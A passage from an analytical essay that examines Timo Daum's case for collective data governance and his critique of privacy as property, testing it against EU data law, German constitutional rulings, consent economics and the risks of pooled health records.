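In Pasquinelli's view, AI does the same on a much larger scale, because a model trained on the traces of many people's work learns how they do their tasks. This explains better than Daum's theory why businesses now pay for models that write code. Daum looked at people mainly as consumers, so he expected better recommendations and adverts. But Pasquinelli goes too far when he says in the 2025 lecture that all knowledge is a division of labour in the broad sense. If the term covers everything, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against him. AlphaGo Zero should probably count as such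 evidence, since it had no human games to imitate.

### A CERN for the digital world

Daum's remedy is to change who owns the technology. He calls for a "CERN for the digital world", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, instead of more competition and transparency. Others had proposed a European CERN for AI to keep up with the United States and China. Daum wants a public research institution that, like a library, gives everyone access to the world's data collections, the platforms and accumulated knowledge. People there would debate how to use data and what goals algorithms should pursue. Daum likes the model partly because the basic technologies of the Web came from CERN and are still in the public domain.

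He doesn't say who would run the institution or pay for it. At the real CERN, member states contribute according to national income and each has one vote in the council. Their contributions come to a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. The 560 billion dollars that Sachenbacher counts for the seven American corporations is several hundred times as much. A public laboratory wouldn't need to match that, because it could build smaller models and wouldn't have to serve millions of paying customers. But it would have to choose among the data, platforms and research that Daum asks for.

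In 2021 he and Sabine Nuss extended the question from one laboratory to the whole economy in *Die unsichtbare Hand des Plans*. According to the bookseller momox books, the volume starts from the premise that capital constantly plans, although its defenders praise the market, and that AI now lets it anticipate customers' wishes in real time. Stojanović (2022), in *Von Ökonomiekritik zum Primat sozialer Kämpfe in modernen Planungsdebatten*, cites the volume as part of a debate on whether such technology could also serve emancipation. A democratic economy could perhaps forecast demand to meet people's needs, as Amazon does for profit.

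Economists have argued about planned economies since Otto Neurath proposed one based on natural resources in 1919. *Demokratische Planwirtschaft in Zeiten von Digitalisierung und Klimakrise*, a 2024 editorial in the journal PROKLA, notes that even some on the left concluded from the failures of the Eastern bloc that an efficient economy needs markets.

Better forecasts address only part of their objection. Netflix knows which film a subscriber picks when every film costs her nothing extra, but not whether she would give up the whole catalogue for a shorter wait at the doctor's. When she pays a price, she reveals something about what she would give up. Planners who abolish prices need another way to find this out, and they can't learn it from Amazon, which buys and sells at market prices.

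A public owner could also abuse its position. In their chapter for the volume, *Zwischen Science-Fiction und Science Fact*, Nosthoff and Maschewski write of uncanny alliances between "Big Tech" and "Big Government" that promise a society run on data. A CERN for the digital world would give governments a great deal of that data. Physicists can share measurements of colliding protons without harming anyone, but much of the data Daum wants to open up is about identifiable people, who may not want it shared.

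## Privacy as property and the case for collective data

In his 2026 book *Lob der Überwachung* ("In Praise of Surveillance"), Daum discusses people who don't want to share their data. In his summary for junge Welt, he calls privacy and data protection "bourgeois categories" that create private property in the digital world. He says that when people on the left shout "My data belong to me!", they picture society as a collection of isolated data owners and fall into a conservative critique of technology. He includes himself among them, writing that "we" upheld privacy and data protection too.

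Daum argues that privacy began as a protection for property and that data protection law now regulates the data business instead of stopping it. He therefore concludes that people should govern data together. He considers the familiar story, in which surveillance attacks our private sphere and the law defends it, incomplete and ideological, though not quite wrong.

### Coke's castle and Mill's sovereign individual

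Daum traces the first right to privacy to pre-industrial England, where the rising bourgeoisie won protection for private space against the state. He cites the saying "My home is my castle", which he attributes to the jurist Edward Coke. The attribution is sound, though Coke actually wrote, in his report of Semayne's Case from 1604, that everyone's house is to him as his "castle and fortress".

The case was about a debt, which fits Daum's link between privacy and property. It fits his point about the state less well, because the ruling protected a house better against private creditors than against the Crown. The judges held that a sheriff could not break into a house to collect a private creditor's debt, but could do so on the king's business if he first asked to be let in.

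Daum then says that John Stuart Mill, in 1848, was one of the first to base the case for privacy on private property, and that Mill wanted sovereign individuals to pursue their interests without interference. Mill published his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1848, but the sovereign individual comes from *On Liberty* (1859). There Mill bases his argument on utility, not property, and separates the case for individual liberty, which Daum ties to property, from the case for free trade.

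The work of the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis is even harder to reconcile with Daum's account of privacy as property. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), they considered property as the basis for protecting private letters and rejected it in favour of the principle of an "inviolate personality".

Even a flawless history of privacy wouldn't establish what privacy does now. Trade unions rely on freedom of association, which also has liberal roots, and Daum presumably doesn't want them to give it up.

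### Does the law make people owners?

Ownership is a poor fit for the rights people have over their personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Someone who lets a fitness app use her location can withdraw her consent at any time and in many cases have the data erased, and she can't sign these rights away. This gives her more power than someone who sells a bicycle, who can't demand it back because she has changed her mind. Over other uses of her data she has less power than an owner, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. She can't stop the tax office from processing her income data, for example.

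German constitutional law is even further from Daum's description. In 1983 the government planned a census with questions on subjects including people's religion, main source of income and journey to work, and threatened fines for anyone who refused to answer. Albers (2024) reports in *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz* that more than a thousand constitutional complaints followed. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", the authority to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's own data.

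They derived it from human dignity and the free development of personality, not from the constitution's guarantee of property. They also denied that it gives anyone "absolute or unlimited control" over their data. They reasoned that information about a person reflects social reality, so it can't belong exclusively to that person.

That is close to what Daum says. The Federal Constitutional Court let most of the census go ahead because a welfare state needs reliable statistics to plan. It struck down the rules that let officials correct the civil registers with census answers or pass individual records to other authorities. The ruling, the founding text of German data protection, therefore allows compulsory collection for the common good, provided the state keeps the answers confidential and anonymizes them as soon as possible.

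Consumer law offers better evidence for Daum. A 2019 EU directive gives people contractual remedies when they receive a digital service in return for personal data instead of money. According to its preamble, personal data are not a commodity, but its rules treat handing them over much like paying. In November 2023 Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, which at first cost 9.99 euros a month on the web.

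Campaigners also talk about data as property. When the privacy activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb warned that companies might get easier access to Europeans' data for training AI, the digital rights magazine netzpolitik.org ran the report by Dachwitz (2026), *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*, under a headline about "digital expropriation". So Daum is right about the slogans and partly right about consumer contracts, but wrong about the constitutional right.

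### Consent and the data trade

Daum's claim that the law organises the trade in data doesn't depend on anyone owning the data. Lawmakers wanted the GDPR to support a working market as well as protect citizens. Its full title covers both the protection of people and the "free movement" of personal data, and its first article forbids member states from restricting that movement within the EU on data protection grounds.

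"Resigned consent", one of Daum's subheadings in junge Welt, describes most people's experience of cookie banners well. The data collected after the click can be used for worse things than advertising. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wenn Überwachungskapitalismus und Überwachungsstaat zusammenwachsen*, reports that German police use data gathered by the advertising industry, and accuses the police of circumventing the rule of law.

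Weak enforcement could explain the same facts. In her speech at Daum's prize ceremony, Katarina Barley said that the GDPR would raise the maximum fine for Facebook from 300,000 euros to about 1.6 billion. The Irish authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros in 2023, but that was only about 1 per cent of the company's revenue that year. Schrems has lost hope in the supervisory authorities, as he explains in an interview with Dachwitz (2025), *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher als dem Rest*.

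If Daum is right, the trade should survive a fair and simple consent rule. Apple tested something like this in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about 10 billion dollars in revenue in 2022. A consent rule can therefore hurt the trade badly when refusing takes a single tap. But Meta's business survived, and because a private company set the rule, the episode does little to show that the law works.

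Individual consent also has a limit that enforcement cannot remove. Suppose a woman stays off a social network, but 150 acquaintances have her number in their phones. If each of them independently has a 2 per cent chance of uploading their contacts, the chance that at least one does is about 95 per cent. Her refusal protects her very little, and each acquaintance has consented only for himself. This is a better argument for collective rules than any in Coke or Mill.

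### Who would govern the data?

In the opening of his summary, Daum says the left should use the potential of digital change for a "radically solidary project", but he names no institution there. There is no firm evidence of which institutions the book proposes. His most concrete proposal is still his 2018 idea of a CERN for the digital world.

German labour law already contains a small example of collective control. An employer who wants to introduce technology that monitors staff needs the works council's agreement, and if they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Nobody owns data in this arrangement. Employees decide together through elected representatives, and they often use that power to limit surveillance, so collective data politics doesn't have to mean collecting more data.

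Two works on Daum's reading list take different approaches from his. One is "Abolish Privacy", a 2025 article in the journal First Monday by Elisha Lim and five co-authors. Lim had already called privacy inseparable from private property in a 2023 conference paper, *Revolutionary Tactics*. Lim studied fourteen newspapers in three countries and found that their privacy coverage in 2019 centred on consumer entitlements, while prisons, hospitals and welfare offices were increasingly using algorithms to make decisions about poor and marginalised people. Lim wants audits that let people challenge what a system has inferred about them, and AI that predicts police violence instead of violence by the poor.

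Lim starts from racism and policing, whereas Daum starts from capital. Some of Lim's examples count against abolishing privacy. Disabled people have to reveal intimate details to get basic support, and transgender people have to disclose their history to get health care or identity documents. These people suffer from having too little privacy, so extending it would help them.

The same problem arises with two other books Daum lists, by Asha Hedayati and Barbara Peveling, on violence in the home. Feminists have long objected that respect for the private sphere protects violent men. But a woman who has left such a man needs the registry office to keep her new address secret.

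The other work is *Datenschlussverkauf* (2026) by Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist in Vienna. Its subtitle refers to "solidarity in the digital world". In 2022, she and her colleagues proposed what they call data solidarity. They would make it easier to use data where the public benefits, compensate people harmed by data use, and return part of the commercial profits to the public. They judge each use by its benefits and risks, so they can keep individual rights without treating data as property. In *Rethinking Privacy*, Weinberg (2017) had also suggested redistributing the profits from big data. Sharing profits requires a tax or levy, which is much simpler than creating a new public owner for the data.

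### Watching and dissent

A change of owner may not matter much to the people being watched. In *Aufruf zu digitalem Ungehorsam*, a column about new police powers, Siepmann (2026) imagines a small window in every living room through which a state security officer could look at any time. Germany has about 41 million households, so there would nearly always be no one behind the window. Even so, Siepmann would stop reading Brecht and be careful what she said about the government.

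Her evidence is a 2016 study which found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by 20 per cent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013. Page counts can't show why any particular reader stayed away, and interest in terrorism also varies with the news, but the drop fits her account. The agency behind the surveillance answered to an elected government, so democratic control evidently doesn't remove the fear by itself.

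Daum could reply that people fear punishment rather than observation, and that a public body without police powers would frighten nobody. That is plausible for traffic data but less so for political opinions, because a later government can give the police access to the data.

The constitutional judges had the same worry in 1983. They thought that people who expect the authorities to record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home, and that this harms democracy as well as the individual. Privacy in this sense is a collective good, and the left has needed it more than most. In the Cologne trial of 1852, Prussian prosecutors used stolen and forged papers against members of the Communist League, and Marx wrote a pamphlet exposing them.

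Tobias Keber, data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, takes the opposite view to Daum in the title of a heise online interview, *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*. Which of them is right depends on the case, since a landlord's tax secrets and a shop steward's messages are both private, but only the landlord has power over others.

### A shared pool of health records

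Health records offer the strongest support for Daum's argument, because researchers can find patterns in millions of them that no doctor could notice. They are also among the most sensitive data. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will open such records to research in stages. Public bodies will grant permits, and researchers will work in a secure environment from which they can't take personal data. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. Companies can also apply for permits, so a drug maker may profit from records that the public supplied.

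Daum would presumably want patients, rather than officials, to decide. Suppose a million patients vote on every study, and 2,000 of them have HIV. A study that might reveal who those 2,000 are could pass with 99.8 per cent in favour, even if all of them voted against it. The pool therefore needs rules that protect a minority against the collective, and these would be a lot like privacy rights.

Letting patients opt out of the data pool need not weaken research much. If a drug seriously harms one in 10,000 patients and 200,000 take it, a complete pool contains about 20 cases. If 5 per cent of patients opt out at random, about 19 remain, and researchers will spot the danger almost as soon. The main problem is that people don't opt out at random. If half of those with a psychiatric diagnosis leave, the results become less reliable for that group. The best remedy is probably to earn their trust,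 since people whom the state forces into the pool may tell their doctors less.

A new government may use collective data for purposes its collectors did not intend. Dutch officials had recorded religion in population registers for ordinary administration, and after German troops occupied the Netherlands in 1940, the occupiers used those registers to find Jews. In 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only part of the records. A collective pool of health data would include records of abortions, addictions and gender transitions. In June 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Trump administration had given immigration authorities personal data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes.

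Not collecting data protects people from a future government better than banning its sharing, because a new majority can repeal the ban. In *Creepy Functions*, a column on the EU's plans for online age checks, Siepmann (2026) concludes that some tools should never be given to the state. One compromise for health records is for hospitals to keep them and run researchers' calculations themselves, sending back only totals, so that there is no central copy for a hostile government to seize. This makes it harder to follow patients who change hospitals, and a determined government could still seize the records from each hospital in turn.

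Daum can fairly point out that private ownership offers no refuge either, since the German police got their data from the advertising industry.

### From "surveillance regime" to praise

In his 2018 prize speech at the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Daum described digital capitalism as a "symphony of horror" made up of unpaid activity, data economy and "surveillance regime". He ended with a call to disclose the algorithms, put the platforms under public control and use the data economy for everyone's benefit. Eight years later he put praise of surveillance on the cover of a book. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because he was objecting in 2018 to surveillance by capital, and nothing in his summary suggests that he has come to like it.

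Daum's goal has changed less than the target of his criticism. In 2018 he criticised the corporations but not data protection, which he now considers part of the problem. He has little to retract from the speech, which did not defend privacy, although his "we" in junge Welt sounds like a confession. The jury, not Daum, spoke of regaining control over "our data".
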